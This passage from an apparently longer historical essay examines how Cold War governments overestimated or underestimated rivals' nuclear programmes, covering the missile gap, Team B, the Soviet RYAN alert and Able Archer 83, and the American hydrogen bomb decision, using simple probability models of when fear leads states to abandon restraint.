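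That same month, the German uranium committee concluded that separating uranium isotopes was too difficult in wartime and turned to reactors for powering ships. Hitler funded rockets instead. Heisenberg later recalled that Germany spent about 5 million marks on nuclear research during the war and perhaps 200 or 300 million on rockets. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942, two months after the Germans had stopped seriously trying to build a bomb.

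The Americans did not learn this for more than two years. *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* discusses a claim that Paul Rosbaud, a spy for British intelligence, reported the German decision at the time, but the evidence is thin. In 1943 the United States created the Alsos mission, a group of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German nuclear research. In Strasbourg in November 1944 they found documents showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in its work on reactors. Quinn (2014), in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, quotes the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, who noted that the discovery came eight months before the first American test.

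The Manhattan Project, which fear of a German bomb had helped start, continued after that fear was gone. *The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein on how the project's purpose had gradually shifted from deterring Germany to striking first, with Japan as the target.

Houghton calls the fear reasonable, given what the scientists knew in 1942. They overestimated the German programme by assuming that Germany would use its ability to the full, but they may still have been right to recommend an American one. If a German bomb could have won the war for Hitler, even a 10% chance of one might have justified the project.

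### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later the Gaither Report, written by an expert panel for President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap". With several hundred ICBMs, the Soviet Union might have been able to destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate.

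Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked on this problem as a young analyst at RAND. *Are you really in a race?* draws on his memoir for the missile figures below and also describes an earlier scare about bombers.

| | American forecast | What the Soviet Union had | What the United States had |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Long-range bombers, mid-1950s** | Hundreds | About 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 | More than 2,500 bombers by 1957 |
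| **ICBMs, 1960–61** | Several hundred | Four in 1961 | About 40 in 1961 |

Ellsberg's figure of four may be somewhat low, since the declassified intelligence estimate of September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers. By either count, the forecast was at least ten times too high.

Khrushchev's boasts contributed to the exaggeration. So did the forecasts, which reflected what Soviet factories could have produced in an all-out effort. Analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would make that effort because it wanted to be able to disarm the United States. Until satellites began photographing Soviet territory in 1960, little evidence contradicted the forecasts.

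The new count also made Ellsberg question whether the Soviet Union had ever been pursuing world conquest, as his colleagues at RAND believed. The Soviet Union had passed up a crash programme in the only years when one might have enabled it to disarm the United States. This does not prove that it had no such aim, because the first Soviet ICBM was expensive and slow to fuel, and a hostile government might also have waited for a better one. But the count did remove a main reason for thinking that an attack was near.

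As in 1944, better information did not end the build-up. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s.

### Team B

By the mid-1970s some critics thought that American intelligence had overcorrected after the missile gap and was now underestimating the Soviet Union. They had some grounds for this. In Latham's comparison, estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers were far too high under Eisenhower but too low under Lyndon Johnson, when the Soviet force was growing quickly. In 1976 CIA director George H. W. Bush let outside experts, known as Team B, draw their own conclusions from the intelligence the agency's analysts had.

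Team B's best-known panel, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the CIA of mirror-imaging, because the agency's analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted stable deterrence, as American leaders did. This was a fair criticism of the method, since analysts who attribute their own government's aims to a rival will underestimate an aggressive rival as easily as overestimate a cautious one.

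Team B's own method was worse in at least one case. American missile submarines were safe only while the Soviet navy could not find them. Navies usually found submarines by sound. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on other techniques, but American intelligence had not seen a working system that used them. Team B thought it strange that so much research had produced nothing, and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed such a system without the Americans noticing.

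The research might have failed. If there was a 10% chance that the Soviet Union had deployed such a system, and American intelligence had an even chance of noticing it, then seeing nothing should have lowered the probability to about 5%. Team B treated the absence of a visible system as a reason for more concern, so it is hard to see what evidence could have reassured it. Soviet submarines did carry some sensors for detecting wakes, but no evidence has emerged that these ever put American missile submarines at risk.

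Team B also expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it had about 235. Latham finds that official estimates of the number of Soviet launchers went from too low to too high during the Nixon presidency and mostly stayed too high until the Cold War ended. On this measure, the CIA was already overestimating Soviet forces when Team B urged it to correct an underestimate.

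A second team can be a good way to expose shared assumptions. *Breaking the ONE* (Pulcini, 2022) cites the political scientist Joshua Rovner, according to whom this exercise eventually lost its benefits because the team's membership was politicised. Bush had appointed critics who thought the estimates were too low, and there was no third team to argue that they were too high.

### Threats that governments underestimated

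After 1945, American officials felt little urgency about a Soviet atomic bomb. US intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most probable date for one, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, predicted it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build one. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

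Houghton traces the mistake partly to the break-up of the wartime organisation that had investigated Germany. Several agencies now shared the work, none had a full picture, and their analysts filled the gaps with guesses based on American and German experience. They also missed how much Soviet spies had learned from the Manhattan Project. Groves, who had correctly concluded in 1944 that Germany would have no bomb in time, was badly wrong about the Soviet programme.

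Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War is another example. Inspectors found after the war that it was much larger and more advanced than the United States had expected. Iraq had bought equipment from companies in many countries, including the United States and Germany, which the Heritage Foundation's *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat* gives as one reason for the surprise. The foundation, a conservative think tank, was arguing that the government was too relaxed about foreign missiles, but the inspectors' findings are not in dispute.

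Underestimating one threat can lead officials to overestimate the next. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Rewards of Being Wrong* describes how North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950, and China's entry into the war that autumn, surprised the CIA. Alarmed officials then expected a Soviet attack sooner. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the US Air Force, thought it could be only eight months away, and he and others talked of striking first. Similarly, after missing a large Iraqi weapons programme before 1991, American officials found it easy to believe in 2002 that Iraq was hiding another.

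### How often the estimates were wrong

Both sides can cite examples, so a better test is to count the errors in a set of estimates chosen without regard to how they turned out. Researchers have done this for American estimates of foreign nuclear programmes, and their results conflict.

Alexander Montgomery produced the count that best supports the charge of exaggeration, and published it with Adam Mount in 2014. An early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), examines 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It finds that the United States overestimated their programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right, mainly for policy-related reasons. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that nine of the 16 cases, including Libya, North Korea and Iran, were overestimates. Montgomery observed that American warnings about North Korea became more ominous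 as relations worsened in the early 2000s.

North Korea also shows that such cases are hard to classify, because an apparent overestimate can turn out to have been a good guess about something well hidden. In 2010 Montgomery doubted the American claim that the country had a developed programme for enriching uranium. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges.

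In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2022) examined American predictions made between 1957 and 1966 about which countries would seek nuclear weapons, and found that close to 80% of the testable ones were correct. The numbers of correct predictions below are calculated from the article's online appendix, which gives the results for 199 predictions.

| | Predicted that a country would seek the bomb | Correct | Predicted that it would not | Correct |
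|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1957–58** | 32 | 14 (44%) | 11 | 7 (64%) |
| **1960–66** | 51 | 43 (84%) | 105 | 92 (88%) |

The late 1950s had 18 false alarms and four misses, as critics of threat inflation would expect, but the 1960s had eight false alarms and 13 misses. The predictions that analysts made with certainty about whether a country would seek the bomb also became more accurate, with seven of 15 right in the earlier period and 61 of 66 in the later one.

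Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures and finds other explanations weaker. The new spy satellites mostly watched countries other than those for which estimates improved. The analysts did not become vaguer, and the improvement began before President Kennedy made proliferation a priority. However, Miller studied estimates of intentions, and an agency can be right that a country wants a bomb but wrong about when it will have one.

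Alex Bollfrass, writing in Good Authority, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Montgomery's. He compared how well American, British and German intelligence tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. By his calculations, American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, and since the 1960s underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. He regards the exaggeration of Iraq's weapons in 2003 as a major exception. West and East German agencies made errors in half of their estimates.

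The researchers may disagree partly because they count different things. Suppose an agency makes 25 estimates for each of 16 countries, and its only errors are three overestimates for each of nine countries. A researcher who classifies countries could report that the agency overestimated most of them, while one who classifies estimates would find that it was right 93% of the time. This difference in counting cannot explain why Montgomery found mostly overestimates and Bollfrass mostly underestimates. They also seem to disagree about particular countries, since Bollfrass uses North Korea as an example of underestimation.

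Some forecasts may have turned out wrong partly because people acted on them. In 1963 Kennedy said that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There were six at most, or seven counting Israel. But predictions like his had encouraged the United States to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and to press allies to give up their nuclear weapons programmes. A forecast of what would happen without such efforts would look exaggerated now even if it had been accurate.

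### What the famous cases leave out

The counts do not show that American nuclear intelligence usually exaggerated the threat overall. Most estimates were right in two of the three studies, and the direction of the errors changed over time. The claim fits the 1950s, when analysts knew little about the Soviet Union and overestimated its bombers and missiles, as well as the number of other countries that would seek the bomb.

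Famous cases give a different impression because people remember estimates that led to something dramatic. These include overestimates that helped cause a war or an arms race, as with Iraq and the missile gap, and underestimates that ended in a shock, as with the Soviet atomic test in 1949. Hardly anyone writes about a correct forecast that a country would not build a bomb.

Exaggeration seems normal to anyone who looks only at alarms, even if the analysts are unbiased. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 suspicions about rivals, 50 are justified. A warning sign appears in 80% of the justified cases and 20% of the others, so it is four times as likely when the danger is real, as in the double-counting example. The sign appears in 230 cases, but only 40 of them are real threats. A historian who studied the alarms would find that 83% were false, while one who studied surprises would look at the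 ten real threats that gave no sign and conclude that the analysts had been complacent.

The share of false alarms depends heavily on how common real threats are. If 500 of the 1,000 suspicions were justified, the same sign would be right 80% of the time. A rival that has kept an agreement for many years probably belongs with the first group, where real threats are rare, so a sudden report that it is close to a breakthrough is more likely to be false than true unless the evidence is unusually strong.

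Knowing that five out of six such alarms are false may not keep a government from acting. After one honest report, the chance that the danger is real is still 17%. The tipping belief in the first stag hunt was 6%, so a state in that position would do better to break restraint.

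## The Soviet RYAN alert of the early 1980s

From 1981 to 1991, Soviet intelligence officers abroad watched for signs that the United States and its NATO allies were preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence and security service, called this effort RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". No attack was coming, so any warning the officers sent home was false. Soviet, East German and American documents show how a government that feared its rival collected evidence for its fear. Historians still disagree about how much Soviet leaders believed that evidence.

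### Why Soviet leaders felt exposed

In the early 1970s, Soviet leaders thought history was moving in their favor. By 1981, according to *A Cold War Conundrum* by the CIA historian Ben Fischer (1997), the KGB had concluded that the United States was winning the Cold War. The Soviet army was stuck in Afghanistan, supporting Cuba was draining Soviet funds, and the American public now supported the largest peacetime military build-up in its history. Soviet analysts thought the new American missiles and bombers were better suited to destroying Soviet missiles in their silos than to deterring an attack.

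Soviet officials worried most about the Pershing II, a missile that NATO planned to deploy in West Germany in late 1983. The United States gave its range as 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow, but Soviet specialists put it at 2,500 kilometres, which was enough. Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov told his Warsaw Pact colleagues that October that the new American missiles were meant for a "decapitation strike", according to a record in a document collection from the National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington.

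*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, is the fullest American study of the alert. It explains why a few minutes of warning mattered. New radars and satellites had given the Soviet Union about 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the United States, but by Soviet calculations the Pershing II missile would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. Probably no more than three political leaders could authorise a nuclear launch, and if time was very short, the general secretary of the Communist Party would decide alone. From November 1982 until his death in February 1984, that was Yuri Andropov, who was seriously ill with kidney disease in his last months.

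Much of the Soviet arsenal was also vulnerable to surprise attack. Most missile submarines were in port, and the bombers needed hours or days to prepare. The missiles in silos could launch within minutes, but somebody had to give the order before they were hit. The Advisory Board estimated that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required. Reagan's announcement of a missile defence programme in March 1983 added to the worry, because a defence that could not stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the missiles that survived an American strike.

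These long-term trends do not explain why the alert began in early 1981, when Reagan had just taken office. Fischer suggests that secret American military operations may have prompted it. At irregular intervals from mid-February, American aircraft flew straight at Soviet airspace and turned away at the last moment, to unsettle the Soviet command and find gaps in its radar. The operations grew bolder, and in the spring of 1983 navy aircraft practised a bombing run over a Soviet military site in the Kuril Islands. The link to RYAN is inferred from timing, and no Soviet document confirms it.

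Soviet leaders also remembered June 1941, when Stalin ignored many accurate warnings of the German invasion. Andropov's generation had lived through the consequences, and Stalin had blamed his intelligence services for them. The KGB therefore had its own reasons to prefer a false alarm to a missed attack.

### The order to look for an attack

Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced the new task in secret speeches to its officers in March and May 1981. On 25 May, with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev present, he said the main objective of foreign intelligence was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. For years historians knew of this speech only from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had spied for Britain since 1974 and defected in 1985. The National Security Archive later published the text from the KGB's archive in Ukraine. The text confirms the order, though it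 does not use the name RYAN or mention the joint effort with military intelligence that Gordievsky described.

Andropov's order not to miss preparations for war did not guard against false alarms. An officer who overlooked such preparations would have failed at the KGB's most important task, while one who reported something harmless had done what Andropov asked. Like Schelling's radar operator, the KGB could reduce its chance of missing an attack only by accepting more false alarms.

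KGB stations abroad, known as residencies, received their first RYAN instructions in November 1981. On 17 February 1983, headquarters sent the London residency and others a longer and more urgent set. The residencies were to watch continually for an American decision to use nuclear weapons and to report at least every two weeks. The Advisory Board notes that they had to report even if they had learned nothing new, which the KGB had never required before.

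Attached to the instructions were seven immediate tasks and 13 longer-term ones. Some were sensible. An attack really would have required unusual activity at missile depots, on military communication lines and among the people who controlled nuclear weapons. Other tasks in the instructions of these years were much less likely to reveal anything:

- checking how much blood was in blood banks, and what donors were paid for it
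- looking for a mass slaughter of cattle and the storage of meat in freezers
- noting lights that burned late in government offices
- following the activities of church leaders
- tracking the movement of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings in the United States.

Each of these signs had some logic. A government expecting millions of casualties might stockpile blood and meat, and rich people with inside knowledge might move their valuables. But the KGB thought the price of blood would rise before a war, and British donors are unpaid. Fischer traces this style of thinking to 1941, when Soviet military intelligence watched the price of mutton in occupied Europe because it expected Germany to need sheepskin coats before invading Russia. Hitler expected to win before winter and bought no coats, so a sign that was supposed to be impossible to fake wrongly suggested that he would not invade.

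The watch was meant to gain time. KGB headquarters thought that seven to ten days would pass between a preliminary NATO decision to attack and the attack itself. It wrote in its instructions that early warning would lengthen the period in which the Soviet Union could take "retaliatory measures". Fischer thinks these measures meant a pre-emptive strike on the Pershing missiles, since a government with a week's warning would have no reason to wait for them to land. This is a reasonable inference from Soviet military doctrine, which favoured striking first if war was certain, but the instructions do not mention any plan to strike.

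### A score for Soviet strength

The KGB also had a computer program, with nearly the same name, that was supposed to measure how much danger the Soviet Union was in. Economists and military specialists had developed it in the 1970s. According to the Advisory Board, it contained 40,000 weighted elements based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept the data up to date, and the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, received the results once a month.

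The program gave the combined power of the United States a fixed value of 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it.

| Soviet score | What it meant to the KGB |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Enough to be safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet score by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical level, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders they could no longer guarantee the country's security. One source said the Soviet Union would attack within weeks of such a fall. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the score, or that the program was connected to any military plan. It could not determine how much the program influenced the Politburo's thinking.

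The precision of the score was misleading. Suppose that Soviet military power was 60% of American power, and that Soviet economic and technological power was 30%. If the program weighted the two equally, the score would be 45. With one third of the weight on military power it would be 40, and with two thirds it would be 50. Changing the weights could therefore move the score across the critical level, or well away from it, when nothing had happened in either country. The Board suggests that a numerical model may have appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

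The KGB's analysts started from the assumption that a United States with decisive superiority might be inclined to attack. RYAN measured superiority but did not test that assumption, so even an accurate score could not have shown that an attack was likely. The United States had not attacked the Soviet Union even during its nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s.

The program is the part of RYAN closest to fear of a breakthrough, because it tracked a power shift rather than the preparations for an attack that the officers in London looked for. The Board calls an attack triggered by a low score pre-emptive, but it would have been preventive if there was no sign of an American strike.

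### How the system produced its own evidence

Many of the people who worked on RYAN did not believe in it. The Advisory Board reports that none of the political officers assigned to it in London thought an American surprise attack was near. Two of them told the head of the residency that Moscow was mistaken. They also suspected that the residency had contributed to the error by sending alarming reports to satisfy headquarters.

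The reports continued anyway, because officers found it easier to send a doubtful item than to explain why they had nothing to send. In March 1984 the London residency learned from a British newspaper about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. It sent the story to Moscow as a top-priority cable "of strategic importance", a label it had not used for more than three years. The same month, a junior officer heard a BBC report on cruise missiles and sent a second urgent message. KGB field reports did not usually name specific sources, so readers in Moscow could not easily tell a newspaper story from secret intelligence.

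In the clearest example, the residency reported a local campaign for blood donors because it matched an item on the list, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. The praise showed the officers which reports Moscow liked, and the report gave Moscow what looked like confirmation from people who knew Britain. The Board calls this a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which the leaders' concern led to more reporting, which increased their concern.

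Coincidences alone could have kept the cycle going. Suppose a residency reports every two weeks on 20 signs, and each sign has a 10% chance of appearing in that time for innocent reasons, independently of the others. The residency would see two signs per report on average, and at least one in 88% of its reports. Ten such residencies would send Moscow about 20 signs every two weeks in peacetime. That total would not be evidence of preparations for war, though a rise above it might be.

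American intelligence may have added to Soviet fears. The United States was running double agents, who pretended to spy for the Soviet bloc and passed it material their American handlers had chosen. The FBI told the Board that the Soviets could have read some of this material as evidence of an American plan to strike first.

East German records show that an allied service also followed RYAN orders despite doubts about them. In October 1983, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East German spymaster Markus Wolf that some KGB residencies were reporting on the signs every two weeks. After further talks with KGB experts in August 1984, Wolf wrote that the list of signs needed revision and that there was a danger of being deceived by them. He wanted constant checks on whether events really amounted to a crisis. In his memoirs, which Fischer quotes, Wolf calls the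 effort a "burdensome waste of time". Yet he had set up a special staff and a round-the-clock situation centre with its own line to Moscow, because orders about RYAN, like any others, were not open to discussion.

There were few ways for doubts about Andropov's views to reach the Soviet leadership. Many of the KGB's senior specialists on the United States had serious reservations, but Andropov was their chief and then the leader of the country. Foreign Minister Gromyko told Soviet ambassadors, who might have offered a calmer view, not to interfere with intelligence work. Even civilian scholars in Moscow, who had seen American policy as hostile but not as preparation for war, began to sound gloomier in early 1983. The Board thinks they had probably noticed that their views differed from the government's. A leader who saw these people moving towards his opinion might easily have mistaken their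 agreement for independent confirmation.

The best documents from London date from March 1984, four months after the exercise that is supposed to have brought the alarm to its height. They show how the system worked once it was running, but not what Soviet leaders had been told through it by November 1983.

### Able Archer 83

NATO practised every autumn for a war in Europe. The 1983 exercises ended with Able Archer, a command-post exercise in which headquarters staff exchanged messages about imaginary forces. It ran from 7 to 11 November and rehearsed the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet troops had invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO replied with a limited nuclear strike and then an all-out one.

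Soviet intelligence knew the exercise from earlier years, but this time the staff used new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and in their messages they moved NATO's imaginary forces step by step from normal readiness to a general alert. The Advisory Board heard that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. According to documents described by the National Security Archive, a larger exercise that autumn had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe on 170 flights made in radio silence. The instructions of February 1983 had warned that an attack might be disguised as manoeuvres, a trick that Soviet war plans also used.

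Gordievsky says KGB headquarters sent an urgent telegram to its residencies in Western Europe on the night of 8 or 9 November. Headquarters wrongly reported that American bases had gone on alert and asked for information. It offered several explanations for the alert, including the recent bombing of the US Marine barracks in Lebanon and the start of a countdown to nuclear war.

Soviet forces also took steps that the Board said American intelligence had previously seen only in real crises:

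- Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert.
- Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them.
- From 4 to 10 November, the air forces suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.
- Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, far more than during earlier Able Archers.

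Viktor Yesin, then an officer in the Soviet missile forces, later recalled that medium-range nuclear missiles also went on combat alert and that his headquarters received news of the exercise every six to eight hours.

American officers in Europe noticed some of this activity. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces there, advised against raising American readiness in response. The Board thought he had been right but had acted on instinct, since nobody had told him that the Soviet Union might be afraid. On 11 November the exercise ended and Soviet forces returned to normal.

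### The dispute over how frightened Soviet leaders were

In 1984 American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had not feared an attack and that its warnings about war were propaganda against the new missiles in Europe. Six years later the Advisory Board rejected that conclusion. It held that Soviet leaders had believed an American first strike was becoming more likely, and that the United States might have unknowingly put relations on a "hair trigger".

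The Board had read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews, but only with American and British officials. Any one of the military steps could have had an innocent explanation, but the Board thought that all of them, along with the speeches and the orders to the KGB, pointed to real fear. It was more cautious about the exercise itself, saying that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge. American intelligence had seen no sign of the large-scale mobilisation it expected before a Soviet attack.

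Fischer agrees that the fear was real and thinks it could have led to a Soviet first strike by miscalculation, but he doubts that Able Archer was the moment of greatest danger. Gordievsky published many RYAN cables, but not the telegram of 8 or 9 November, and senior Soviet officials later said they had never heard of the exercise. Fischer concludes that Able Archer made a greater impression in the White House than in the Kremlin.

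*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles 2020) draws on archives in former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" in November 1983 and that the Warsaw Pact watched the Able Archer exercise calmly. Miles objects that the story of a near-war comes largely from Gordievsky, who told it in several books. Soviet memoirs discuss the crises of 1983 at length, especially the shooting down of a Korean airliner that September, but do not mention Able Archer. Miles also cautions against treating American officials' belief that Soviet leaders were afraid as evidence of actual Soviet fear.

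Some former Soviet officials gave interviews after the Cold War or near its end, and the National Security Archive's collection includes several of them.

| Official | Position | What he recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Viktor Yesin | Missile forces | Forces went on alert. They knew it was an exercise but could not fully exclude an attack. |
| Sergei Akhromeyev | General Staff, later its chief | No immediate threat of war, but he thought the United States might start one. |
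| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff | Frightening situations, but never a sense that an attack was imminent. The KGB may have exaggerated. |
| Gelii Batenin | General Staff | The tensest time since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but no personal fear of imminent war. |
| Vitalii Kataev | Communist Party defence adviser | A "pre-wartime period", with staff on duty every night. |

These men agree more than the historians do. They describe a tense time in which professional soldiers took precautions against an attack they did not expect. Danilevich's remark also suggests that the fear was stronger in the KGB, which ran the warning system, than in the General Staff, which knew more about how wars begin. But the officials were speaking years later, and officers have little reason to admit they panicked.

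The lack of evidence in the other sources is harder to interpret. Akhromeyev did not remember the name Able Archer, but he called Autumn Forge, the larger series of exercises to which it belonged, one of NATO's most dangerous. An official who had never heard of Able Archer might therefore still have worried about Autumn Forge. The available Politburo minutes mention no fear of an attack, but by then Andropov was governing from a hospital bed, where nobody kept minutes. The lack of evidence in the allied archives is a stronger reason to doubt that Moscow expected an imminent attack. Moscow had recruited the East German and Czechoslovak services to look for this danger, so it would probably have told them if it had thought war was days away.

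Miles seems to be wrong that RYAN was only a project on paper, unless "operational" means a finished system. Residencies had their instructions by February 1983, and Kryuchkov's conversation with Wolf confirms that some were reporting by October. Many people were collecting signs of war for the Soviet Union in November 1983, but it had no reliable way to interpret them. The KGB set up a section of 50 officers to process the reports only around the start of 1984, and Wolf was still asking for a better list of signs that August.

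Both sides even cite the same document. In July 1981 Andropov told Erich Mielke, the East German minister for state security, that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He said the Americans wanted enough superiority to "check" the Soviet Union and then declare checkmate without fighting, but added that he might be wrong. Miles quotes this to show that Andropov did not expect an attack, while the National Security Archive quotes it, including his admission of doubt, to show that he thought one possible. Read plainly, it describes a fear of being at a stronger rival's mercy in peacetime, the fear that drives Fearon's declining state. Two months after ordering the KGB to look for signs of a surprise attack, Andropov seems to have been more worried about a power shift than about an attack.

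### Why the fear did not lead to an attack

Even a Soviet leader who took the warnings seriously had a strong reason not to strike first. In September 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff and one of the harshest Soviet critics of American policy, wrote that only "suicides" would gamble on a nuclear first strike, because the defender would always have enough weapons left to retaliate.

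Suppose that peace is worth 10 to the Soviet Union, attacking a United States that had no plan to attack is worth −80, striking just before an American attack is worth −90, and being taken by surprise is worth −100. The formula then gives a tipping belief of 90/(90 + 10), or 90%. Soviet leaders could have thought an American attack more likely than not and still done better to hold back, as long as they put its probability below 90%.

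The same formula shows why the Pershings and the vulnerability of Soviet forces were dangerous. If striking first could destroy many of the American missiles, so that the outcome was −50 instead of −90, the tipping belief would fall to 90/(90 + 50), or 64%. No document shows that a Soviet leader's estimate came near either figure, so RYAN cannot settle what a government does when its belief passes the tipping point. It does show that a warning system can give a government signs of a danger that does not exist, and that the government may respond by raising its alert and asking for more signs.

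The Soviet Union abandoned some restraint at the end of 1983, when it walked out of the arms talks in Geneva and went ahead with new nuclear missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. It did so openly, in response to the publicly visible arrival of American missiles in West Germany. Months earlier, it had threatened to deploy more missiles, and it did not need RYAN reports on possible signs of war preparations, such as activity at blood banks, to carry out that threat.

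RYAN outlasted the tension that had produced it. In September 1987, Soviet intelligence was still compiling a regular summary of signs of a sudden nuclear attack, and that month's issue covered the elimination of intermediate-range missiles. Residencies kept sending reports every two weeks until November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved.

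## Four Cold War decisions made in fear of a rival's weapon

No document shows that the fear behind RYAN brought Soviet leaders close to attacking. But a government that would never go as far as starting a nuclear war might still abandon restraint by building or testing a weapon because it thought its rival was about to get one. American and Soviet leaders faced that choice several times. In four of these cases, enough evidence is now available to compare what leaders believed about the rival with what was true, and to ask whether fear or something else drove the decision.

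### The American hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists, led by the physicist Edward Teller, called for an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon then known as the "super". It would use an atomic bomb to set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. No agreement prevented either country from building one, but neither had done so yet, and the United States could still renounce the weapon or propose that nobody build it.

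The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers what to do. Their chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The members saw no limit to the size of the explosion, because deuterium was cheap and designers could keep adding more. They expected a bomb small enough to deliver by air to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones and to devastate hundreds of square miles. Its use would kill huge numbers of civilians, and none of the eight members present supported an all-out effort to build it. They also recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they did not object to nuclear weapons in general.

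The eight disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six, including Oppenheimer, wanted it to give up the weapon unconditionally. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted it to invite other countries to make the same pledge. The two men thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because existing instruments would very probably detect a programme advanced enough to test a bomb. The committee had found that only a full test could show whether a design worked, so a country that cheated would have to reveal itself before it had a weapon it could trust. But by then it might have done years of secret research and be well ahead of a country that had kept its word.

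Supporters of the hydrogen bomb thought the Soviet Union would certainly get one in time. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, they believed that forgoing an American one would at best be a deliberate decision to become a second-class power. In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, said it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not.

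Oppenheimer and the other five members of the majority accepted that the Soviet Union might succeed, but argued that an American programme would not deter it from trying. If it ever used a hydrogen bomb, they said, America's many atomic bombs would be about as effective a reply as a hydrogen bomb. So they and the Joint Chiefs disagreed mainly about S, the outcome for a state that restrains itself alone. In the first stag hunt, S was −30 and the tipping belief was 6%. If the atomic stockpile raised S to 0, the tipping belief would be 2/(2 + 2), or 50%. An official who put the chance of a Soviet hydrogen bomb at 30% should therefore have supported an American one if the Joint Chiefs were right about S, and opposed it if the committee was right.

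President Truman settled the matter on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted a few minutes. According to an official who was there, he asked whether the Russians could do it, heard that they could, and said that in that case the United States had no choice. He did not ask whether the Soviet Union would hold back if the United States did, and nobody tested this by proposing Fermi and Rabi's pledge to Moscow. Truman also faced pressure at home, because news of the secret debate had reached the press and influential members of Congress wanted the bomb. That pressure came largely from the same fear of the Soviet Union.

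The fear was partly justified. In June 1948, more than a year before the American debate, the physicist Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Andrei Sakharov, joined a Soviet study of whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. The atomic bomb was still the higher priority, so the Soviet Union was not yet racing to build a hydrogen bomb.

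The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a powerful bomb the following August. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) describes the Soviet device as a large atomic bomb boosted by fusion, and therefore rejects the common conclusion that the Soviet Union was only about ten months behind. The Soviet Union first tested a design like the American one in November 1955, three years after the American test. The committee's majority had been too optimistic in 1949, when it doubted that the Soviet Union would succeed within ten years. These dates don't show how quickly the Soviet Union would have moved if the United States had held back.

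Sakharov later doubted that American restraint would have made any difference. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the Soviet nuclear programme, already understood what the weapon could do and would have gone ahead regardless. He thought they would have taken an American renunciation as a trick or a sign of weakness or stupidity, and tried to exploit it. Sakharov was a junior scientist at the time and had no direct knowledge of Stalin's thinking, but he knew the system well.

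If Sakharov was right, q was close to 1, and restraint made sense only if a Soviet monopoly would have done the United States little harm. The committee's majority thought the atomic stockpile would keep that harm small. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, later argued similarly that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and still caught up. Stalin died in March 1953, more than two years before the Soviet Union had a true hydrogen bomb, and his successors might have been more receptive to a pledge.

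### The nuclear test moratorium

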